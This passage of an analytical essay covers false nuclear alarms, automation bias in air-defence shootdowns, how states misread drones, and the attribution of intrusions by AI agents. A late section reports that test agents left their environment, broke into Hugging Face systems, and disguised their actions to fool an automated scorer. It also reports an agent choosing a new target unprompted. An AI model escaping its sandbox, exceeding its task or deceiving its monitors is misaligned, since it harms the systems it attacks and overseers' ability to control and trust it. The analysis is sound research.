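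Other evidence suggests that Soviet leaders were exaggerating their fear to stop NATO from deploying new missiles in Europe. One document collected by the National Security Archive contains the phrase "rattling their pots and pans". The historian Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), found little sign of panic in Eastern bloc archives. Both sides may be partly right, because officers can raise readiness as a precaution without believing that an attack is coming. The alert could have been a response to a very small probability of attack, like the starting of bomber engines in 1980.

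The intelligence effort had a weakness similar to a shared sensor fault. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, said that his colleagues abroad did not believe the alarming reports they sent home, but sent them because Moscow had asked for them. Moscow could then count many reports as separate confirmations, although its own request had produced them all.

### Safeguards or luck

Hart and Goldwater counted how often American alarms reached each level. In 1979 NORAD held 1,544 routine display conferences and 78 about detections that might have threatened North America. In the first half of 1980 it held 2,159 and 69. There were four threat assessment conferences in those eighteen months. As far as anyone outside the system knows, there has never been a missile attack conference.

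The figures that Barrett and colleagues use for 1977 to 1983 total 999 conferences about possible threats and six threat assessments. By this count, about one possible threat in 167 reached senior officers, and none reached the president.

The senators wrote that the United States was "in no way" close to nuclear war in June 1980, because trained people judged the data at every step and only they could order a response. Brown told Carter that the safeguards would prevent any offensive action based on false information, but that the incidents "weaken further my confidence in the computer system". GAO's auditors thought the false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis".

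The Soviet reaction gives GAO's view some support. Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the 1979 alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". When reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might respond to an American alert and start a chain reaction, an official could only express hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

Sagan objects in *The Limits of Safety* that these alarms came at fortunate moments. Had one coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious confrontation, officers might have been more willing to believe it. He cites a false alarm during the Cuban missile crisis. On 28 October 1962, radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile launched from Cuba was about to hit Florida. They had been running a test tape just as a satellite came over the horizon, and the two together looked like an attack. The predicted time of impact passed before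 anyone could respond, and no bomb went off.

Sagan also complains that organisations are slow to learn, and the record on this is mixed. NORAD launched fighters in November 1979 but not in June 1980, so it had learned something. After 1979 it built a separate test facility for $16 million, and after 1980 it changed the format of the test message. But the 1980 fault was unrelated to the 1979 one, and a later GAO review found that false events "have not stopped".

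The counts can also be used to estimate roughly how many alarms in a crisis would still be unresolved when the president had to decide. Barrett and colleagues assume that officers need about 3.5 minutes on average to resolve an alarm, and that the chance of its being unresolved after *w* minutes is *e*^(−*w*/3.5). By that formula, 14 per cent of alarms would outlast Blair's seven-minute window for the president, and 56 per cent would outlast a two-minute window. At the average rate for 1977 to 1983, a 30-day crisis would bring about 12 possible threats. If these assumptions are about right, leaders with a seven-minute window should expect one or two of those threats to be unresolved at the deadline. An unresolved alarm need not lead to a launch, since a president can choose to wait.

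Barrett and colleagues estimated the annual chance that the United States or Russia would launch in response to a false alarm. They listed the steps that would have to occur together, gave each a range of probabilities, and drew 10,000 combinations at random. Assuming a launch is possible even in calm periods, they found an average chance of 2 per cent a year and a median of 0.9 per cent, with 90 per cent of results between 0.02 and 7 per cent. The average fell to 1 per cent and the median to 0.3 per cent when they assumed that leaders would believe an alarm only in a crisis.

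Crises therefore account for about half of the average risk, although under the model's assumptions they take up only about 0.16 per cent of the time, so a day of crisis is roughly 600 times as dangerous as a calm one. In the model, leaders in a crisis have to decide on weaker evidence, because a warning from one kind of sensor is enough to force a decision.

The absolute numbers are much less reliable, because nobody knows how likely a president is to launch on a convincing false alarm. For a crisis, Barrett and colleagues treat every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which gives an average of one-half. For calm periods they use a single case, Yeltsin's in 1995, which gives an average of one-third. That seems very high for a leader with no reason to expect war. Barrett and colleagues accept that some of their inputs are probably too high, but add that the model also omits many ways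 the system could fail.

The absence of such a war does little to narrow the range. The modelled procedures had been in use since 1975, and a constant risk of 2 per cent a year would give a 47 per cent chance of no such war in the 37 years to 2012. Even a risk of 7 per cent a year would give a chance of about 7 per cent. The data are also old, because NORAD has not released its counts of false alarms since the mid-1980s.

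The restraint view is therefore well supported for isolated alarms in calm periods, when officers have dismissed hundreds of them. Sagan's view is more persuasive for crises, partly because there have been so few crises that a convincing alarm has hardly ever tested the safeguards at the height of one. In 1962, the test ended before anyone could make a decision.

Better software might help with the ordinary alarms. Agahi reports that in 2024 the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman was developing a program to reduce false missile tracks by checking an object's speed, shape and altitude. The program might have screened out the falling rocket body of October 1979. If software halved the average time needed to resolve an alarm, the expected number of alarms still unresolved at the deadline in the 30-day crisis would drop from 1.6 to 0.2.

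The alarm of November 1979 would have been harder for software to catch. Its data came from a simulated Soviet attack, and warning software also has to be trained on simulations. A program that received only the processed data would probably have found an excellent match with the simulated attacks it was trained on. To reject the alarm, it would have had to check whether the satellites and radars had detected anything, as the officers did.

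## Can people catch a machine's error in the time they have?

Armed forces that automate targeting usually promise to keep a person "in the loop", meaning that someone must approve an action before it happens. This protects against a machine's error only if that person has a reasonable chance of noticing the error. The officers who dismissed the November 1979 alarm had several minutes and could ask whether the satellites and radars had detected anything. An air-defence crew may have less than a minute and no other source to check the screen against.

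### Errors of omission and commission

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine gave no alert. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong instruction without checking it or despite other evidence against it.

In the 1990s the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both in a simple flight simulator. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes how 80 students steered with a joystick while watching a map and a set of gauges. They had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge entered its red zone, where it stayed for up to ten seconds. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The researchers told these students that the aid could fail but that the map and gauges were always right.

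The table shows the average number of correct responses per person. The unaided score for the third row follows from the totals.

| What the aid did | Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Gave no alert | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3 per cent of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65 per cent of its wrong instructions, even though they guessed that only about 82 per cent of its instructions were correct. The true figure was 94 per cent.

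The results also show roughly how much human approval helped. About 6.4 per cent of the aid's instructions were wrong, compared with 4.5 per cent of the instructions that students followed. The students rejected only about a third of the wrong instructions, although they could have caught all of them by looking at the map or gauges.

Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message. The experimenters had reminded them of five other signs of fire, and the pilots said afterwards that the message alone was not enough. A study by Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that airline pilots were also likely to "remember" expected signs that had not been there. An inquiry that relies on a crew's honest memories may therefore overestimate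 how much evidence the crew had.

In her next experiment, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs and found no significant difference in either kind of error. Neither telling students that they must verify every instruction nor displaying the word "Verify" beside it made a significant difference. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand reduced errors of commission from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six but had no effect on errors of omission. However, the second student in each pair was also doing multiplication problems and watching the same display, so an officer with a separate sensor and no other task might do better.

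### Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

Writers on automation disagree about what went wrong aboard USS Vincennes. The Forge attributes the error to a misidentification by Aegis, while Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin write in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) that Aegis correctly identified the airliner and the crew rejected the result. The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found instead that Aegis had recorded the aircraft's movements and transponder code correctly but left the crew to work out what the aircraft was.

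The ship fired about seven minutes after Iran Air Flight 655 took off. The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first considering the plane a possible threat and deciding to fire, while also fighting Iranian gunboats. The recorded data showed an aircraft climbing steadily along a commercial airway and transmitting a civilian code. But some of the crew reported that it was descending towards them, and one operator reported a military code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. He had probably picked up that code from another aircraft on the ground at the airport.

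The inquiry concluded that stress and an expectation of attack had probably led the crew to distort the data without realising it. The crew would have done better to rely on the recorded track, so this was not automation bias. The main displays also did not show altitude, so operators had to compare successive numbers on a small readout to see whether the aircraft was climbing. Iran's leaders treated the shootdown as deliberate. According to The Forge, Ayatollah Khomeini called it a "barbaric massacre" and urged Iranians to fight America.

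In the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, the machine misclassified the aircraft and its operators accepted the classification. On 23 March, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. A British Ministry of Defence inquiry found that the system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The soldiers operating the battery believed a missile was diving at them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

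The crew did query the Tornado's Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) equipment, which answers an electronic challenge with a code. They received no reply, probably because the equipment had failed, and this seemed to confirm the machine's mistake. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the crew could not easily compare the track with the wider air picture.

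On 2 April another battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and killed its pilot. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the two accidents to a combination of human and machine failures, made easier by a habit of leaving the system on its automated settings. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found in 2005 that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The task force also pointed out that coalition aircraft had flown 41,000 sorties, so even a very rare failure was likely to endanger an aircraft.

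### Flight 752 and the Gettysburg

Early on 8 January 2020, a few hours after Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq, an Iranian air-defence unit near Tehran shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, killing all 176 people aboard. According to Iran's accident investigators, soldiers had moved the unit's launcher and failed to realign it properly, so the directions it displayed were off by 107 degrees. The airliner, which was leaving Tehran, therefore seemed to be coming from a different direction, and the operator took it for an attacker.

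The operator had less than a minute between detecting the aircraft and firing. The rules required him to get permission, but his message did not reach the command centre, and he fired without an answer. He fired a second missile about 30 seconds later. Canadian officials complained that Iran's report did not adequately explain why the unit had fired, so its account of his reasoning deserves some caution. If that account is accurate, he could have studied his display for much longer without finding the alignment error. He needed a separate source of information, such as the airport's list of departures or a colleague with another radar.

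The cruiser USS Gettysburg was in a similar position when it fired on two US Navy F/A-18s over the Red Sea in December 2024. The Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, had attacked the cruiser's carrier group with drones and missiles earlier that night. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the jets were returning to the carrier while the cruiser's control room was changing shifts. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and its IFF system had malfunctioned. The jets appeared on the screens as "unknown", and the crew thought they were anti-ship cruise missiles.

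TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* says that the sailors on duty did not know about the IFF fault. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos how the Navy shot down its own jet* (2025) adds that they thought all friendly aircraft had already landed. The missing IFF replies therefore looked like evidence of an attack. This resembles an error of omission, except that the sailors fired because replies were missing, when they should have waited.

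An example with invented numbers shows how much the fault mattered. Suppose that working equipment gets a reply from 99 of every 100 friendly aircraft and from no enemy missiles, and that before checking for a reply, the crew thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a contact is hostile. If no reply comes, their estimate should rise to 92 per cent. If the equipment works only half the time, it should rise to just 18 per cent.

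The Gettysburg fired both missiles between 23:25 and 23:26 GMT. The first destroyed a jet after its two crew members had ejected, and the second passed one or two plane lengths behind a second jet. The ship's crew had perhaps a minute to recognize the first mistake before making the second. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, but Air Force Times reports that for almost five minutes the officer in charge of the watch gave no order to stop. The ship had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

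The Navy's investigators found that, despite the faulty equipment, the captain's decision was wrong given all the information available to him. The Washington Times (2025) reports that they judged the shootdown preventable. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also attributes the shootdown to a lack of joint training and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that sailors did not challenge the mistake strongly enough. The cruiser had operated with the carrier group on only seven of the previous 45 days.

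Station HYPO's blog commentary *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* claims that an operator recognised a jet from its radar emissions and pressed a button to report it, but that the report got stuck in the computer system. The claim is unconfirmed. If it is true, a sailor on the ship caught the error in time but had no working way to tell the captain.

### Does knowing about AI help?

These crews used older software, mostly based on fixed rules. Later experiments have tested how people respond to advice they think comes from AI. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly. They then received advice that the survey attributed to an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong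 at random.

Participants with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. A short introduction to AI could therefore make an operator more likely to defer to it.

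However, this part of the study measured how often people changed their answers, and changing an answer is sometimes correct. Participants had averaged only 53 per cent in the practice rounds, close to the score expected from guessing. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart has good reason to take advice from anyone who might be able to.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9 per cent for the comparison group. Among trials where the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8 and 18 per cent after adjustment for factors such as practice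 scores and knowledge of AI.

Military training may explain part of this difference, but the experiment cannot isolate its effect. The cadets answered 77 per cent of the practice questions correctly, against 52 per cent for the public, and took the survey three years after the public did. The cadets responded sensibly to information about reliability, changing their answers nearly twice as often when the survey said the adviser had been extensively tested.

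Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which they call algorithm aversion. This figure is probably too high. The number of cadet trials they analysed, 516, is about equal to the total number of easier trials with AI advice, so they seem to have included trials where the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. Cadets who were already right and kept their answer would then count as averse to the algorithm.

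The results are some evidence that future officers can resist bad advice when they can check it. The experiment did not test errors of omission, and no participant was in danger or at the end of a long shift.

### What a real check requires

A person who approves a machine's recommendation needs some evidence that is not affected by the same error. The Patriot crew had the result of an IFF query, but it was misleading because the Tornado's equipment had failed. With decision-support systems, an error may arise before the person sees anything, since Rosen and Anderson-Samways write that these systems can combine several steps of analysis into one recommendation. A commander who receives three ways to strike a target may not notice that the software has left out the option of waiting. They also warn that language models can give users the answers they want, for instance by underestimating civilian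 harm when an accurate estimate would complicate the mission.

The person also needs to know how the machine tends to fail and whether it is working now. The Gettysburg's new shift could not have learned from general training that the IFF equipment was faulty that night. They needed a clear warning from the previous shift, and preferably another on the display beside every contact labelled "unknown".

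Whether more reviewers would help depends on the task. The reported American pace in Iran was about 340 targets a day. If a careful review took 20 minutes, each day's targets would need about 113 hours of work, or at least 15 officers doing nothing else on eight-hour shifts. A large headquarters could provide them. But extra reviewers would not give a ship's crew more time to check a single contact before a missile arrived.

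Finally, the person must be able to say no. A weapon that fires unless somebody stops it will fire if its operator is confused or distracted. Requiring the operator's approval would prevent this, but could leave a ship undefended against a real missile. An officer may also hesitate to refuse if he expects blame for missing an attack but not for following the software.

Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that simply placing a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security, and that human control can make some tasks more dangerous. When a catapult launches an F/A-18 from a carrier, the pilot must keep his hands off the control stick because the computer sets the correct angle more reliably. He still watches the launch closely and remains responsible for the aircraft. However, engineers can test a catapult launch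 thousands of times under known physical conditions, which they cannot do with an enemy's intentions.

### Compared with people working alone

People also make deadly mistakes without much automation. The destroyer crews in the Gulf of Tonkin spent hours fighting an attack that did not exist, and the Vincennes crew misread data that their computer had recorded correctly. A machine that makes mistakes may still be safer than the people it assists.

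The Forge replies that the overall error rate is the wrong measure, because undetected errors are the most dangerous. It also argues that people become less attentive when they switch from controlling a system to monitoring it. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied.

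Better software can reduce the number of undetected errors even if it makes people less careful. Suppose an older system makes ten errors in 1,000 engagements and its crew catches five. A newer system makes two, but its crew trusts it completely and catches neither, so two errors get through instead of five. The Forge is right to count undetected errors, but that count can favour automation.

In Skitka's first experiment, the aid prevented an average of about 11 mistakes per person when it worked and added about six when it failed. If all mistakes were equally serious, the aid was useful overall. If each added mistake did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as each one prevented, the students would have done better without it. In air defence, the balance depends on which mistakes the aid prevents and which it adds, since one might mean firing at an airliner and another failing to stop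 a missile.

To settle the question for a military system, researchers would need to randomly assign trained crews to face the same simulated encounters with or without the software, and count wrongful shots separately from missed attacks. Running the software alone would show whether the crew's approval improved its decisions. The software should fail about as rarely as it does in service, because frequent failures would keep the crews unusually alert. The tests should also last a full shift, since a 12-minute survey is unlikely to reproduce the inattention that can develop over several hours.

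Such a study would have to be large. If crews without the software fired wrongly in 2 per cent of encounters and crews with it in 1 per cent, researchers would need about 2,300 independent encounters in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. They would also need to include faults that the crew does not know about, like the Gettysburg's broken IFF. Testing only working equipment would probably make the software look safer than it is.

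## Do adversaries misread what uncrewed and autonomous systems do?

After the Gettysburg shot down an American jet, the Navy could question its own crew and inspect its own equipment. A government that finds another country's drone over its territory can do neither, so it has to infer whether anybody ordered the flight. This is harder when nobody was aboard and software may have chosen the route.

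Four broad explanations are possible, and each calls for a different reply.

| What lies behind the act | Example | Reply that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders ordered it | A drone sent to test a neighbour's radars | A warning or limited retaliation |
| Leaders permitted it, and a commander or the software chose it | A patrol drone with authority to fire attacks a boat | A demand for tighter limits |
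| It was a mistake | A jammed drone drifts over a border | An explanation and repairs |
| The owner had lost control | A hijacked drone, or software that exceeds its task | Help in stopping it |

If Jervis is right that leaders overestimate how much of a rival's conduct is centrally planned, they will tend to choose the first row too often and retaliate for accidents.

### A destroyer outside one port

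*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong and colleagues, 2020) reports a RAND wargame that explored this problem in a future East Asia, where the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance a dominant China. All four countries had AI and autonomous systems. On the American and Japanese side, people made most of the decisions and machines did much of the dangerous work. China left many battlefield decisions to AI and had more of its people exposed to attack.

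An account from Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation lists the moves in order. China declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States replied with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, China's central AI decision-support system, but the attack did little harm because the carrier was so old-fashioned. American and Japanese ships then exercised around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, with their missile defences set to full autonomy. China watched the exercise but did nothing more.

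Next, China's AI sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The Americans could see no point in this, and the blockade failed. China turned to unrestricted submarine operations to keep Japanese civilian ships in port, and sank an uncrewed cargo ship. When the allies sent anti-submarine forces, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. The allies found this unacceptable and sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths of the game. China answered with a full-scale missile attack on the allied fleet, which suffered casualties and withdrew. The Americans said they would have considered attacking Chinese carriers next.

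Yuna Wong, the lead author, recalled in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the first deaths "really raised the temperature". She also said the machines had escalated in ways people did not expect and could not manage.

The players seem to have misread each other at least twice. The Americans did not know what the one-ship blockade was for, and China may have thought attacks on uncrewed ships and aircraft carried little risk because nobody died in them. RAND concluded that escalation is more likely when machines decide and people are exposed to attack than when people decide and machines are exposed. The game only partly supports this, because the side that relied on human decisions was the first to kill anyone. RAND also blamed the speed of the autonomous systems for inadvertent escalation, but the Sasakawa account shows confusion about China's purpose much more clearly than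 any effect of speed.

Some players changed their systems' autonomy settings to show resolve. Sacks explains when such a signal might work, using the example of an autonomous blockade that fires on any foreign vessel within a set distance. The blockade works as a tripwire if the ships reliably do this and the rival knows it. A rival that hasn't understood may sail on, perhaps expecting a human captain to hesitate. It cannot see a software setting from outside, so it has to take the owner's word or watch a demonstration. China's indifference to the exercise is consistent with a missed signal, although China may have understood the signal and not wanted to attack at that point.

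RAND calls the work exploratory and asks for more games. A single game can't separate the effect of autonomy from the effect of its particular players. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, add that wargames bias players strongly and unrealistically towards action. The machines' behaviour was also partly guesswork, because neither China nor the United States had deployed such forces on a large scale.

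### When nobody was in the aircraft

In *Wargame of Drones*, Erik Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested whether a country responds differently when the aircraft it loses had nobody aboard. He randomly divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams, each acting as an American planning cell. In the scenario, a fictional state, Katunia, had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of a neighbouring ally. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone, while the other three read that it was an MC-12 and that all four people aboard had died. Each team had 30 minutes to write a plan.

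All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes on Katunia, and none of the four that lost a drone did. Luck is an unlikely explanation, even in such a small study. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams would have chosen strikes anyway, the chance that they would be exactly the three that lost a crew is 1 in 35.

The drone teams proposed diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts for later flights and a show of force, partly because they feared that doing nothing would invite attacks on crewed aircraft. But one officer summed up his team's view as "We are not going to war over a Predator." The other teams talked more about American resolve and bringing the bodies home, and two planned to send forces into Katunia to recover them. They still chose targets that would limit Katunian casualties.

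In these games, the people aboard the crewed aircraft died. Lin-Greenberg surveyed 158 American officers to separate the effect of having people aboard from the effect of their deaths. On average, the officers chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been rescued or captured.

The players faced a written script instead of an opponent, and none of them had to worry about voters. They knew who had fired, and the drone was remotely piloted and had done nothing unusual. The experiment therefore tested how people respond to losing a machine, and provided little evidence on whether they can understand what a rival's machine is doing.

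### How both results can hold

The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. In RAND's game, the allies tolerated the blockade and the loss of the cargo ship, and used lethal force only after China had also shot down their aircraft. Lin-Greenberg likewise expects repeated attacks on drones to eventually bring stronger responses.

He also reports another wargame, which indicated that players may be more willing to shoot at a rival's drones when they expect little retaliation. Drones could make each incident less dangerous but incidents more common. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a country flying crewed aircraft loses one a year, and that loss has a 30 per cent chance of leading to a serious exchange. If it flies drones instead, it loses ten a year, each with a 4 per cent chance. The chance of at least one serious exchange in the year then rises slightly, to about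 34 per cent. With five losses it would be about 18 per cent. Nobody has good estimates of how much more often states shoot at drones, so drones could raise or lower the overall risk.

In his later book, Lin-Greenberg writes that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder", as quoted in MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*. Leaders gain more options for responding without killing anyone, but there are also more actions whose severity two governments may rank differently, as happened when China sank the cargo ship.

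Uncertainty about a rival's machines may matter more once fighting has started. In the CSIS exercises, not knowing the rival's algorithms made escalation more likely only after the two states had begun fighting below the nuclear threshold. The exercises were small, but this result is consistent with the change in RAND's game after the first deaths.

### Drones over the Gulf, Punjab and Poland

Real incidents are harder to compare, as the two from 2015 that Lin-Greenberg begins with show. In October, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. His theory predicts the stronger response to the loss of the jet, but the jet was also the second aircraft Russia had lost in two months.

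On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down an American RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone worth about $130 million. Iran said the drone had entered its airspace, which the United States denied. President Trump at first suggested that someone on the Iranian side had made a mistake. Iranian commanders described the shot as a deliberate message, and one said his forces had spared a crewed American aircraft flying nearby. If they were telling the truth, Trump at first misread the shot, which probably made it easier for him to show restraint.

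After Iran shot down an uncrewed US aircraft, Trump prepared air strikes but called them off, saying that the expected Iranian deaths would be out of proportion to the loss. The United States retaliated with a cyberattack. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) credits the absence of a crew with preventing a wider war, and Trump said that having somebody aboard would have made "a big, big difference". This is good evidence for Lin-Greenberg's mechanism, but Trump was also weighing Iranian lives, which would have mattered whatever Iran had shot down.

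The India–Pakistan fighting of May 2025 began with Indian missile strikes on 7 May. The next day Pakistan reported shooting down Israeli-made Harops, drones that circle over an area and dive at a target such as a radar. India said it had attacked Pakistani air defences in response to Pakistani drone and missile attacks the night before. Pakistan denied making those attacks. India then reported 300 to 400 more Pakistani drones over 36 places in one night, and inferred that Pakistan was probing its air defences and gathering intelligence. On 10 May the two countries struck each other's military bases and agreed to a ceasefire.

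Neither government seems to have thought the other's drones had strayed over the border, but their purpose was harder to judge. India described its attack on the air defences as a reply in kind. Pakistan could reasonably have seen it as preparation for larger air strikes, much as Posen feared that Moscow might misread NATO raids on its radars. Drones let both countries attack for two days without sending pilots over the border, but the fighting still escalated. Since the Indian missile strikes had already killed people, we cannot tell from this case what would have followed an exchange of drones alone.

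During a Russian attack on Ukraine on the night of 9–10 September 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Polish airspace, and Polish and allied aircraft shot down several. Governments disagreed about whether anyone had ordered the drones there. Russia said it had not planned to hit targets in Poland. Belarus said jamming had sent drones off course and that it had warned Warsaw. Trump said the incursion might have been a mistake. The Polish government rejected this, and its foreign minister argued that one or two drones might stray by accident, but not 19.

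His argument is strong if each drone strays independently. Suppose 400 drones flew that night and each had a 1 per cent chance of crossing the border by accident. On average, four would cross, and the chance of 19 or more crossing would be less than one in 10 million. But jamming can divert many drones at once. The crossings would then share a single cause, and their number alone would be much weaker evidence of intent. The drones' routes, fuel and programmed destinations would be better evidence, but investigators need time to recover and examine the wreckage.

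Poland and its allies responded before they were certain whether Russia had sent the drones deliberately. They shot at the drones and held consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty, and within days NATO announced that it would reinforce its eastern air defences. These measures made sense whether Russia had acted deliberately or carelessly, and none of them required an attack on Russian territory. The crisis did not widen, perhaps partly because nobody had died in Poland.

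### Intrusions that nobody ordered

A drone usually leaves wreckage with recognisable parts, but an AI agent that breaks into a computer network may leave only a record of what it did there. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a paper on tracing agents to their owners, distinguishes harm that an operator intended from unexpected harm caused by a legitimate task, though the victim often sees the same requests in either case.

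Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to IDM's *OpenAI's models autonomously hacked a tech startup*, Hugging Face already suspected an autonomous agent but did not say whose. According to AND Magazine's *The Intruder That Answers To No One*, OpenAI noticed the activity on 19 July, traced it to its own agents on 20 July and announced this on 21 July. The public therefore knew of the attack for five days before learning who was responsible.

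Reporting took much longer in a second case. An AI agent gained access to an Australian government portal on 18 June, and the government received a report of it on 10 September, 84 days later.

An official who had to guess during those intervals would have had good reason to suspect a hostile state. In the same month, agents broke into Taiwanese government systems in twelve waves and took more than 2,500 personnel files, according to Il Foglio's *How AI agents end up running amok (humans are to blame)* (2026). The suspected attacker had links to China, but Taipei named no culprit when it confirmed the intrusion in mid-August. The official could not have inferred from the use of agents alone that somebody had directed the attack in Taiwan and nobody had ordered the one on Hugging Face.

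Signs of concealment could make an official more confident that an intrusion was deliberate without making that judgement more accurate. Suppose nine in ten intrusions by agents are deliberate, and attackers hide their tracks in 60 per cent of those. If the official assumes that runaway agents hide theirs only 5 per cent of the time, signs of concealment raise the official's estimate that the attack was deliberate from 90 to 99 per cent. If runaway agents actually hide their tracks as often as attackers do, the probability stays at 90 per cent. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack found agents disguising their actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they reviewed, but AND Magazine reports that the deception was aimed at an automated scorer.

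*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) separates three questions: which state's system acted, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment. Answering one does not answer the others. A foreign ministry that traced an intrusion to an American company's agents would know whose software had acted, but might still suspect that Washington had ordered it. The best evidence that nobody had ordered the intrusion would be the company's instructions and logs, and the ministry would have to trust the company or the American government to provide complete records.

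American agencies have begun to treat AI actions that no one ordered as a separate category. On 16 October they published voluntary guidance on "control incidents", in which highly capable agents breach the limits on their task or on human oversight without direction from an operator or an adversary (Eurasia Review, *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*). The guidance covers reporting, among other practices (Townsend 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*). It should help companies keep the right records, but a foreign government may not see them in time, and a state that had ordered an attack could claim to have lost control. The new US–China channel for AI incidents might help those two countries share information sooner.

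Automation is poor evidence of an accident. In November, Otto (2026) reported an attack in which people had deliberately set an AI system to work (*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). The agents left conspicuous traces, which could help investigators find the source faster.

Several analysts think such uncertainty could lead to escalation between states. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that AI may make confident attribution impossible, and that hostile acts short of war could turn a minor crisis into a major one without the usual intermediate steps. It also notes that states have not made clear how they would regard an attack on their AI infrastructure. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, consider how small wars might draw in great powers. They argue that Cold War patrons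 could restrain their proxies partly because the patrons had hours to decide and could plausibly say that a proxy had acted on its own. They expect autonomous systems and shorter timelines to weaken both advantages, and judge it somewhat likely that this route raises the risk of great-power war, but do not estimate by how much.

The two incidents are weak evidence for this. Neither was a military exchange. Hugging Face is a private company, Australia is an American ally, and no state is known to have retaliated for either intrusion. Tests do not give a usable rate either. The UK's AI Security Institute found unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of 122 test runs, but Eurasia Review points out that the testers had allowed internet access and disabled some safeguards. The two cases do establish that identifying the source can take days or months, even when its owner is a company that eventually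 admits responsibility. A government can usually wait that long after a theft of files, but waiting would be much harder if the intrusion had disabled its air defences during a crisis.

Some agents also make it hard to tell an ordered act from a permitted one. Il Foglio describes a session, observed by Unit 42 security researchers, in which an agent failed against its first target, judged it to be of little value and, without being told to, looked for a better one. The owner of the next target would have had good reason to think that a person had chosen it.

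## When does adaptation turn an exchange into a spiral?

An agent that looks for a new target after a failed attack is adapting to a setback. If a rival's systems do the same, each side is adjusting to an opponent that is also adjusting. The exchange then grows or dies down depending mainly on whether its loop gain is above or below 1.

### Three versions of one exchange

Suppose countries A and B trade limited attacks, and a single number measures how severe each attack is. A responds with 1.2 times the severity it perceives, and B with 0.8 times. If A starts with an attack of 10, B replies with 8 and A answers that with 9.6. The loop gain is 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, so each round is 4 per cent milder than the last, and A's attacks halve in severity every 17 rounds. The severity of A's attacks still adds up to 250 before the exchange dies out, 25 times that of the first attack.

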